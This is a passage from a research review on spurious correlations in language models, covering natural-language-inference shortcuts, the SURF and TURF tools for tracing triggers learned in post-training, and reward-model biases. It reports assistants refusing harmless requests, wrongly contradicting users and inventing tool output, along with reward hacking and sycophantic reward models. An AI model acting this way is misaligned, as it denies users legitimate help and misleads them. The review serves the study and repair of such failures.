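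*Better than Balancing* also removes selected examples, but uses attribution to find those that contribute most to a spurious correlation. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the data unchanged and looks for the cue in how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. Its guarantee does not cover correlations that are natural in the data, and many correlations between words and labels in real text could be of this kind.

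### Generating new examples and rejecting biased ones

If the trouble with reweighting is a shortage of counterexamples, a language model can write more. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce inference pairs and used RoBERTa-large to discard those whose labels looked wrong. They then built a new dataset in batches, a procedure they call z-filtering:

1. Compute z for every feature in the dataset so far.
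2. List the features most strongly associated with each label.
3. Reject any new example that has one of the listed features together with its associated label, and keep the rest.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

The features included single words, bigrams, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only classifier. When GPT-2 was trained only to imitate SNLI, the filter rejected about 85% of its output, so adding that output without filtering would have strengthened the biases. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-2 to avoid the words that had led to rejections.

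Training BERT-base on filtered versions of both the original and generated data raised its accuracy from 80.3% to 82.8% on the hard part of SNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier fails, but lowered it from 90.5% to 88.1% on the full test set. Training on the MNLI version raised its accuracy on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%. Adding only filtered new pairs to the full original MNLI data improved accuracy by 2.7 points on the hard part of MNLI and by one point on the ordinary test, so a model can become less biased even if the biased examples stay in its training data.

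Wu and colleagues got a better result than Serrano and colleagues, but the two studies measured bias differently. The result fits both of Serrano and colleagues' main explanations, since Wu and colleagues balanced bigrams as well as words and added new examples. Their datasets were also nearly twice as large as the originals, which may have helped. RoBERTa-large filtered the generated examples, so BERT-base may also have learned some of the task from the stronger model's selections.

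Filtering helped larger models less. The average gain over five tests was 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base, 1.2 for RoBERTa-large and 1.1 for ALBERT-xxlarge. Larger models may have relied less on the cues that the filter removed, or they may have had less room to improve because they started with higher scores.

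## Comparisons of small and large models

Measuring how much models of several sizes rely on a cue tests the substitution claim more directly than measuring how much filtered data helps them. The comparison isolates the effect of size only if nothing else differs, but larger models have often also been trained on more text, trained for longer or given different prompts.

There is good evidence that larger fine-tuned models rely less on word overlap, although longer training can have much the same effect. The evidence on weaker cues is much more limited.

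### Word overlap in fine-tuned models

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) fine-tuned base and large versions of several models on MNLI and tested them on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. The table shows each model's median accuracy over six training runs, first on pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer, then on pairs where it gives the wrong one.

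| Model | Passes through MNLI | Base version | Large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 97.3% / 3.6% | 91.1% / 27.6% |
| BERT | 6 | 62.0% / 43.5% | 82.6% / 68.0% |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 99.4% / 9.7% | 99.8% / 81.4% |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 98.0% / 76.8% | 99.6% / 92.4% |

After one pass, the gap between the two kinds of pair was 90 points for RoBERTa-base and 18 for RoBERTa-large, although the models' accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs differed by only 1.9 points. Five more passes reduced RoBERTa-base's gap to 21 points, nearly as large a reduction as switching to the larger model.

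A small gap does not always mean high accuracy, though. BERT-base's gap fell from 94 points to 19 with longer training, but its average accuracy over the two kinds of pair was only 53%. The model had largely stopped following the overlap rule but had not learned to judge these pairs.

The benefit of size also depended on the task, so a result from one dataset may not hold for another, even for an obvious cue like word overlap. Bandel and colleagues trained models to recognise duplicate questions and tested them on PAWS, the paraphrase test with high word overlap. After six passes through the training data, the gap was 68 points for RoBERTa-base and 71 for RoBERTa-large. The best model they tested, ELECTRA-large, recognised only 42% of the non-paraphrases.

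Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models start with an advantage from pretraining because they learn better from rare cases. On sentences to which language models assign low probability, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had 15% to 33% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the base versions. On high-probability sentences, their perplexity was only 4% to 8% lower. This fits the idea that large models learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule, but the high-probability sentences were already so easy that no model could have improved much on them.

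Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers tested a wider range of model sizes in *Generalization in NLI* (2021). They ran the experiment with both a widely used training library and their own training program, and got noticeably different results.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI, library | HANS, library | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 80% | 51% | 52% |
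| BERT-base | 110 million | 84% | 54% | 69% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 86% | 72% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87% | 73% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83% | 67% | 69% |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy on MNLI rose by 15 points while accuracy on HANS stayed at chance, so size helped on HANS only above a threshold. RoBERTa-base did as well on HANS as BERT-large with about a third of the parameters, which suggests that its pretraining helped. ALBERT-base, which reuses one set of weights in all its layers, easily beat BERT-medium with a quarter of the parameters, so parameter count is not always a good measure of a model's ability. Changing the training program raised BERT-base's score by 15 points, almost as much as tripling its size did.

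In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, a newer model family that answers from a prompt, all trained on the same amount of text. Accuracy on HANS, MNLI and SNLI rose with each increase in size, from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion parameters, provided the prompt contained at least one worked example. Training length mattered here too, because an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on only 2 trillion tokens never exceeded chance on those three tests, while the fully trained Llama of that size did.

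### The study behind "ever-smaller" correlations

Schwartz and Stanovsky say that the exploitation of spurious correlations "becomes more prominent as the models grow in size" and that stronger models can pick up subtler correlations. For both claims they cite only *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), which supports part of the first claim and does not test the second.

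Li and colleagues tested six sizes of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, on four multiple-choice tests of common sense. All six were trained on the same dataset, without further training on the tests. Li and colleagues counted the answer with the highest average probability per word as the model's choice. In the answer-only condition, they left out the question, much as a hypothesis-only classifier receives no premise. The table compares the smallest model (44 million parameters) with the largest (280 billion).

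| Test | Guessing | Answer only | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a story continues) | 25% | 25.8% → 57.0% | 28.0% → 79.1% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 60.2% → 73.2% | 62.6% → 80.5% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 33% | 35.5% → 36.3% | 42.0% → 50.2% |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 50% | 48.5% → 50.8% | 51.3% → 71.1% |

On HellaSwag and PIQA, larger models were clearly better at picking the right answer without the question. This also affects their scores with the question, as a simple identity shows:

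log p(answer | question) = log p(answer) + log [ p(answer | question) / p(answer) ]

The first term on the right does not depend on the question, so an answer that sounds likely by itself has an advantage in models of every size unless the experimenters score answers by the second term alone. Li and colleagues recommend either scoring answers that way or reporting how much the score with the question exceeds the answer-only score.

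But the share of the models' success that the answers alone could explain hardly grew with model size. On PIQA, the answer-only score accounted for 81% of the smallest model's margin over guessing and 76% of the largest model's. On HellaSwag, the share was between 55% and 59% for the four largest models. Larger models gained more both from the answers alone and from reading the question.

Like a hypothesis-only score, an answer-only score can include knowledge of the world. For example, one correct answer in PIQA is to draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles and put a candle in each one. A model may rate this as more plausible than putting the candle somewhere absurd by using general knowledge about candles rather than a bias in the dataset.

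The experiment did not measure the strength of individual cues, so it cannot show that larger models use weaker cues. It also poorly matches the arms race that Schwartz and Stanovsky describe, in which developers fine-tune models on each new dataset, because a model that never sees a dataset's labels cannot learn its annotators' habits. The flat answer-only results on WinoGrande suggest that filtering can work. Its creators had filtered out easily solved examples, and a model 6,000 times as large did no better than guessing. HellaSwag's creators had also filtered their data, but with less success.

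The warning about subtler cues has nonetheless persisted. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) balances a set of logic problems so that superficial features no longer predict whether a statement is provable, but cautions that models "may still exploit higher-order features or artifacts". The caution is sensible, but it is not evidence that models do this.

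### Bias at low word overlap

Tests like HANS contain only pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined pairs with less word overlap. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI and sorted SNLI's pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise.

| Shared words | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
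|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Some, but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The familiar bias towards entailment appeared only when the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. At low overlap the models were biased towards non-entailment, and this bias covered a wider range of overlap levels. Product of experts and two other debiasing methods helped at full overlap but made almost no difference at low overlap. Years of work on HANS had therefore left the low-overlap bias largely untested.

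Some of the gap at low overlap probably arises because entailment is harder to recognise there than non-entailment. A model has to recognise several paraphrases to accept that "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game" follows from a premise about young people playing poker. It is much easier to see that a woman sitting in a tree with a bird is not beating eggs for her husband's breakfast.

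Rajaee and colleagues used base-size versions of both models, so they did not test whether size changes this bias. RoBERTa's gap was smaller than BERT's (27 points versus 41 for pairs with under 20% overlap), but the main difference between the two models is pretraining. Testing BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on the same pairs would take little compute and would provide direct evidence on the substitution claim, because low overlap is a cue that the standard challenge set missed.

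They also tested BERT without fine-tuning to find where the overlap bias comes from. It scored 57.5% on entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% on the others, so it showed little preference for either answer. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. They conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. However, the model without fine-tuning scored only 42% on MNLI, so it may have shown little bias because it could barely do the task.

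### Cues from pretraining

Large models that answer from a prompt may never train on an inference dataset, but they can still learn biases from their pretraining text. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) found two such biases in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B.

The first is attestation bias, in which a model accepts a hypothesis because its training text seems to support it, whatever the premise says. To estimate what a model had memorized, the researchers asked it whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails that he is a politician from Texas, became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not. The right answer was then nearly always "not entailed", though a manual check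 found that about 10% of the new premises still entailed their hypotheses by accident.

The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailed" when they had already called the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). Names seem to trigger the models' memories. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in the original pairs with other common names of the same type, which leaves the right answer unchanged. GPT-3.5's recall (the share of entailed pairs it accepted) fell from 92% to 55%, but only to 67% when the new names were rare.

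The second habit is relying on how common the wording is. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore guess "entailed" whenever the premise's phrase is rarer than the hypothesis's. With random premises and the names hidden, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailed" when the premise's phrase was the rarer one as when it was the more common one. This cue is subtle, since few people reading the examples would think to count how often "consists chiefly of" and "contains" appear in books.

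A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the dataset can miss both habits. Suppose the dataset pairs the hypothesis "Google owns YouTube" once with the premise "Google bought YouTube" and once with "Google praised YouTube". The same hypothesis then has both labels, so the classifier can do no better than guess. A model that answers from memory will still label both pairs "entailed" and get the second wrong. The classifier measures how well the hypotheses predict the labels in that dataset, whereas attestation bias comes from text outside it. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) draws the same distinction. The classifier also can't detect the frequency cue, because that cue depends on comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

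The effect on performance can be severe. McKenna and colleagues scored models on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect classifier gets 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where relying on memory would give the right answer and 10.8 on pairs where it would give the wrong one. PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

These results are good evidence for the third part of the substitution claim, that the usual tests miss some cues. They provide little evidence about the second part, because the study used only the largest model of each family. PaLM has eight times as many parameters as LLaMA-65B and made the attestation error at about the same rate, but the two were also trained on different text. Larger models memorise more, so they might rely on memory more, but they may also be better at detecting when a premise doesn't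 support a conclusion.

### Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat on HANS with four kinds of prompt, and concludes that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer directly. Averaging the paper's figures over the three HANS rules shows a less regular pattern. Each cell shows accuracy when the rule gives the right answer, then when it gives the wrong one.

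| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70% / 37% | 98% / 16% | 69% / 43% |
| Direct answer, after three examples | 59% / 56% | 92% / 24% | 100% / 3% |
| Step by step | 66% / 41% | 55% / 58% | 72% / 47% |
| Step by step, after three examples | 71% / 38% | 66% / 40% | 75% / 53% |

Reliance on the rules rises steadily with model size only in the second row. Without examples, the 13B model did worst and the 70B model did slightly better than the smallest. The 70B model's scores of 100% and 3% can't be explained by it answering "entailed" whatever the pair, because with the same prompt it scored 58% on a balanced sample of MNLI, more than it could have scored by always giving one answer.

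The examples in the prompt seem to cause much of the trouble. They came from MNLI, where high lexical overlap usually goes with entailment. When Yuan and colleagues took the examples from their shortcut tests instead, GPT-3.5's accuracy on pairs where the overlap rule fails rose from 39% to 90%. A larger model may draw stronger conclusions from three unrepresentative examples, which would be a different problem from learning a shortcut in training.

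Larger models were no longer at a disadvantage when they reasoned step by step. The 70B model had the best average accuracy with both step-by-step prompts, but it still got only about half of the pairs right when the rule was wrong.

The newer LLaMA 3 models made few errors on the simplest of the three rules, lexical overlap. On pairs where that rule misleads, direct answers were right 89% of the time for the 8B model and 97% for the 70B model. On pairs where the constituent rule misleads, such as "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited", the scores were 40% and 11%. The 70B results are close to what the substitution claim describes, a larger model that handles the plain version of a cue but fails on a more specific version. However, step-by-step reasoning raised the 70B model's 11% to 72%. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 49% on pairs where the constituent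 rule is right, so part of the apparent gain was a general shift towards answering "not entailed".

Even GPT-4 had trouble with negation. When Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant but true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, and it answered "contradiction" more often. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it scored 83% without the addition and 67% with it.

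### Examples that larger models get wrong

If a large model has picked up a new shortcut, it should get some examples wrong that a smaller model gets right. Such examples are easy to find, but most are due to chance. Two copies of BERT-base that differ only in the random choices made during fine-tuning disagree on about 8% of MNLI examples.

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) averaged out this noise by pretraining ten copies of each of five sizes of BERT, fine-tuning every copy five times, and calculating how often each size got each example right. Because they did the pretraining themselves, they could keep the data the same for all sizes, which few other comparisons do.

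They then compared copies of BERT-mini, which has 4 layers, with copies of BERT-large, which has 24. On 4.2% of MNLI examples, the share of copies that answered correctly was at least 40 percentage points lower for the large model. To estimate how many such gaps would arise by chance, they mixed the copies of both sizes into two equal groups and compared those, and found gaps this large on only 0.35% of examples. The large model was therefore truly worse on roughly 4% of examples, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher.

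Some of these examples were mislabelled. In a blind check, Zhong and colleagues judged the label clearly correct for 66% of the MNLI examples on which the large model was much worse, compared with 86% of the others. They found no interpretable pattern in the correctly labelled ones.

When a larger model fails on examples that a small model gets right, it might be relying on an unknown shortcut, or it might have stopped using a known one. A small model that always answers "contradiction" when it sees "not" will get some difficult examples right by luck. A larger model that has given up this shortcut has to solve those examples properly, and will sometimes fail. Some losses are therefore expected whether large models replace known shortcuts with unknown ones or simply abandon shortcuts. Checking whether the lost examples contain negation or high word overlap would help distinguish the two explanations.

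The errors that much stronger models make on these datasets are less informative. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B had answered incorrectly and found some ambiguity in all of them. In one, 31 of 100 human annotators agreed with the model. An ordinary MNLI score can provide little information about weak cues once most of the remaining errors are matters of interpretation.

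### Reasoning models and other recent systems

The most relevant recent results come from models that answer questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, rather than with a list of suspected cues. The model and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading association could explain. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say it is raining even though the sun is visible.

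To test each explanation, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, which left 124 different associations. The benchmark is one of the few built from cues that nobody had named beforehand.

The table compares models from the same developers. The first results column covers the 124 original images, the second covers the generated images with the misleading feature, and the third covers ordinary questions from the same sources. Guessing would score about 41%.

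| Model | Original misleading images | Generated misleading images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8% | 23.4% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |

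The larger Llama model was better on ordinary questions and worse on both sets of misleading ones, as the substitution claim would predict. The two Qwen models hardly differed on the generated images, while GPT-4o did twice as well as GPT-4o mini on them. On the original images, the two Llama models differed by only eight questions. GPT-4o scored low on those images because the questions were selected from ones it had already got wrong. The pairs show no consistent effect of size.

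o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, had the highest scores on the generated images, but they still did far worse there than on ordinary questions. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the generated images from 43% to 48%, and warning it about misleading features raised it to 58%. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

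Training made a much bigger difference than size or prompting. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B Qwen model on generated images for some associations and tested it on original images for other associations. Its accuracy on those images rose from 35% to 78%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell 14 points. They suggest that the model had learned to ignore distractions in general. It may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would raise accuracy on a benchmark made entirely of misleading images and lower it elsewhere.

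Shaib and colleagues also ran their synonym test on Llama 4 Maverick, which is much larger than the OLMo 2 models in which they had planted grammatical patterns. On prompts for an inference dataset, OLMo 2 7B scored 61% on templates it had originally answered correctly and 46% on the others, while Maverick scored 84% and 81%. Maverick seemed much less sensitive to the template, but it differs from OLMo in training data as well as size. On tweets, Maverick's results were too erratic to interpret, with 33% on synonyms and 83% on templates filled with random words.

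*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when they receive information that weakens it. Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly said that the new information weakened the conclusion, yet still answered that the conclusion followed. Switching on extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B without changing the model's size, so the improvement came from how the model used what it knew.

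Reasoning does not remove every learned association. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) tested models based on DeepSeek-R1 on questions about social groups and found that they were more accurate but "retain elevated bias", and that stereotypes could appear in their reasoning steps. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to identify a cue as irrelevant, but the model can also use the extra steps to justify an answer based on that cue.

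## Unintended correlations in the training of released assistants

Most of the models in these comparisons learned one task from one dataset or answered from a prompt. A released assistant goes through post-training, a series of stages that follow pretraining. Developers first fine-tune it on many datasets of prompts and answers, each meant to teach one thing, such as writing code, solving mathematics problems or refusing harmful requests. They then train it to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Each fine-tuning dataset has its own sources and accidental style, so a model can learn to choose a behaviour based on the style of the prompt.

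Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that this happens widely and name the problem after the separate chunks of data. Their best example is the question "Is 5+8=13?", to which Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that the sum was wrong and then gave 5+8=13 as the right answer. Haiku could evidently do the sum, but something in the question triggered a denial. Disagreeing with a user is often right, and the training data contain many examples of it but rarely show when the model shouldn't disagree.

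Haiku rejected most small sums in this form, except when the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. Murray and colleagues then reworded a similar question and asked each version 20 times.

| Question | Answers of "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

They found no clear rule behind these differences. An accidental correlation in Claude's training data could plausibly have caused the denials, but this is only a guess because the data are not public.

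### How SURF searches for failures

To find such cases, Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF. It needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial systems. A search runs as follows:

1. The user describes a failure, such as contradicting someone who is right.
2. The program draws up to five attributes from a long list, such as "The query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It does this about 360 times per round.
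3. The target model answers, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100. Scores above 70 mean an unambiguous failure.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and uses them to weight the attributes for the next round.

The weight of attribute a is

w(a) = Σ s_j, summed over the kept prompts that have attribute a

where s_j is the score of prompt j. An attribute found in three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 gets a weight of 240, so the program draws it more than twice as often as one found in a single prompt with a score of 90. The search typically runs for up to 20 rounds, with about 15 searches in parallel.

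The table shows the share of the final 75 outputs that were failures, for four of the five behaviours tested. The fifth, needless mathematics, was rare in most models.

| Model | Needless code | Ignoring distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
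| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

The search keeps whatever fails, so these rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. A rate of 100% means that the search easily filled its list with harmless prompts that the model refused. Sonnet 4.5, for instance, refused to write a routine PHP function, apparently because the request mentioned vouchers and invoices. The attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts, which may have made that model's failures easier to find. Newer models have since replaced all the commercial ones in the table.

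The failures did not depend on exact wording. Murray and colleagues reworded 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. But they tested the models without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude greatly reduced the failures, so people using Claude's app would probably see fewer.

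### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

The research institute Ai2 has released the training data for its model Tülu 3, so the suspected cause can be checked. A second program, TURF, starts from a bad answer and searches for the training data that caused it. Beforehand, a language model describes each of the roughly 940,000 training prompts with ten short attributes, and each response with another ten. TURF sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups of similar meaning.

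When Tülu 3 fails, one judge model describes the answer without being told what is wrong with it, and another picks out the attributes most responsible for the failure. TURF retrieves the 1,000 response attributes in the training data most similar to these and counts how often each group of prompt attributes occurs with them. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

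Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with code. For this behaviour, TURF gave formal and elaborate vocabulary in the prompt a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Few people looking for shortcuts would have thought to test for this link. TURF doesn't compare the count with how common an attribute is overall, so a very common attribute could rank first just because it is common.

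Some of these links lower test scores. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of the dataset's prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of the dataset's responses call a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it makes up the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, use of the library rose by 50% and accuracy fell.

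They also put 1,500 logic questions into the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which ask for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed, so the new layout probably didn't just make the questions harder.

### Removing the suspect examples

Murray and colleagues changed the data and retrained to test two of the correlations that TURF found. One of the datasets used to train Tülu 3 is CoCoNot, which has about 11,000 prompts and teaches the model to push back against users. About 250 of the prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the responses correct the mistake. After training, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

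Removing the false-invention examples reduced these denials, and so did adding questions about real inventions, paired with proper answers. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the changes did little harm to that ability. Removing the rest of CoCoNot reduced the denials further, which suggests that different parts of the data had reinforced the same behavior.

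The other test concerned "I hope it is correct", the phrase that Jiang and colleagues had also traced in Tülu 3's data. Over 100,000 training examples pair two-part mathematics problems with this phrase, and 93% of the responses to problems with parts marked "1." and "2." contain it. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from all the examples, the retrained model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without it, the model's use of the phrase varied with the mixture, so the model had learned roughly how often to say it rather than a fixed rule. A much weaker correlation might therefore produce a habit too slight for anyone to notice, though they didn't test one that weak.

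These experiments changed only the fine-tuning data and left out the later stages of reinforcement learning. For three other habits, Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 after fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The habits grew stronger or weaker in ways the researchers could not predict, but generally did not disappear.

### Tülu 3 at three sizes

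Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three share their fine-tuning data and have very similar later training, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons of size. Murray and colleagues measured three learned habits:

- giving very short answers in Malay or Indonesian
- leaving out any introduction when the prompt contains "Write a Python function"
- using a particular solution format when a mathematics problem comes with a character's backstory

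For each habit, they added the trigger to a set of prompts and measured how much the behaviour changed. All three models had clearly learned the correlations. The smallest overfit to them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that large models abandon shortcuts altogether, because the 405B model had kept correlations that no standard test looks for. The substitution claim says that larger models rely on such cues instead of obvious ones, but this result does not show that they rely on the cues more. The cues are obscure, since few people would think of testing for a backstory, but they are not weak, since a trigger can predict a response format very reliably within its own dataset.

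The choice of habits may also have favoured the small model. Murray and colleagues mainly tested the 8B version, so they could easily have missed a correlation that only the 405B version had learned. Running SURF on the largest model and testing its failures on the smallest would check the substitution claim more directly.

The Claude results are mixed too. Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three, did far better than Haiku 4.5 on refusals and contradictions but slightly worse on needless code. The models may differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

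### How reward models learn accidental preferences

In the preference stage, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers often use the results to train a reward model. This is a language model that gives each answer a single score, r. Training minimises

L = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

where σ converts the difference in scores to a probability. The assistant then learns to write answers with high scores.

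A slight bias in people's comparisons produces a slight difference in the reward model's scores. Suppose two answers are equally good, but people choose the longer one 52% of the time. The reward model's loss is lowest when the longer answer scores log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08, higher.

Training the assistant can then magnify the lean. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

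new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. If the assistant used to write the long and short answers equally often, it would write the long one 69% of the time with β at 0.1, and 98% of the time at 0.02, the value in one of their experiments. Real training stops short of this ideal, and reward models do not fit the comparisons perfectly. Still, a lean too small to matter much in a classifier could become obvious in an assistant.

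### Biases found without a preset list

Researchers already knew that reward models tend to favour long answers, bold text, confident wording and agreement with the user. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for preferences without starting from a fixed list. It trained a language model to read two answers and propose what made the reward model score one higher. To test a proposal, another model added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score, the proposal was used in further training as an example of a good explanation.

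For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests after training, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for a method that used preset attributes.

They used 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to identify six suspect preferences: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, straying into related topics, assertive wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. Padding and assertive wording are forms of the known biases towards length and confidence. The preference for numerical uncertainty is less familiar, and would favour an answer that adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an estimate with no basis for the figure. Earlier ideas partly shaped the search, because the explainer's training data included two collections chosen to cover known kinds of reward hacking, meaning ways for answers to score well without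 being good.

Other searches have also found both known and new biases. *UNMASK* recovered length, formatting and refusal wording from a preference benchmark. Wang and colleagues, who found the preference for triple spaces, also found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B favoured answers with invented details about events that never happened, which the judge model preferred only 16% of the time. Skywork also favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad range of prompts, so a test on mixed prompts would have missed that preference. Wang and colleagues caution that an assistant may never learn some of these biases, since it would seldom write triple spaces, for example.

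Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for specific biases and reported two that were new for such models. One was a preference for answers in certain positions in a list, which researchers had already documented in ordinary language models. The other was a bias for or against the writing styles of particular language models. They measured style by the probability one model assigned to a text, relative to other models. This measure's correlation with the reward averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. The cue is weak and spread across the whole text, so a person reading the answers would be unlikely to notice it.

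Two of the five reward models were trained with the same recipe, one with 0.6 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion. The table shows how often each preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested, counting only questions it got right without the suggestion. It also shows each model's average correlation with writing style.

| Reward model | Agreed with the user's wrong answer | Correlation with model style |
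|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 0.09 |

The well-known bias fell by almost half, and the obscure one by about a quarter. This fits a version of the substitution claim in which weak cues fade more slowly than obvious ones, but not a version in which weak cues grow. A single pair of models is too little evidence to establish either version.

### Attempts at repair

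He and colleagues used their six preferences to make new training pairs. They rewrote rejected answers to include a suspect feature, so that the feature no longer predicted the preferred answer. As a control, they trained the same reward models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features.

| Reward model | Before | With ordinary data | With targeted data |
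|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

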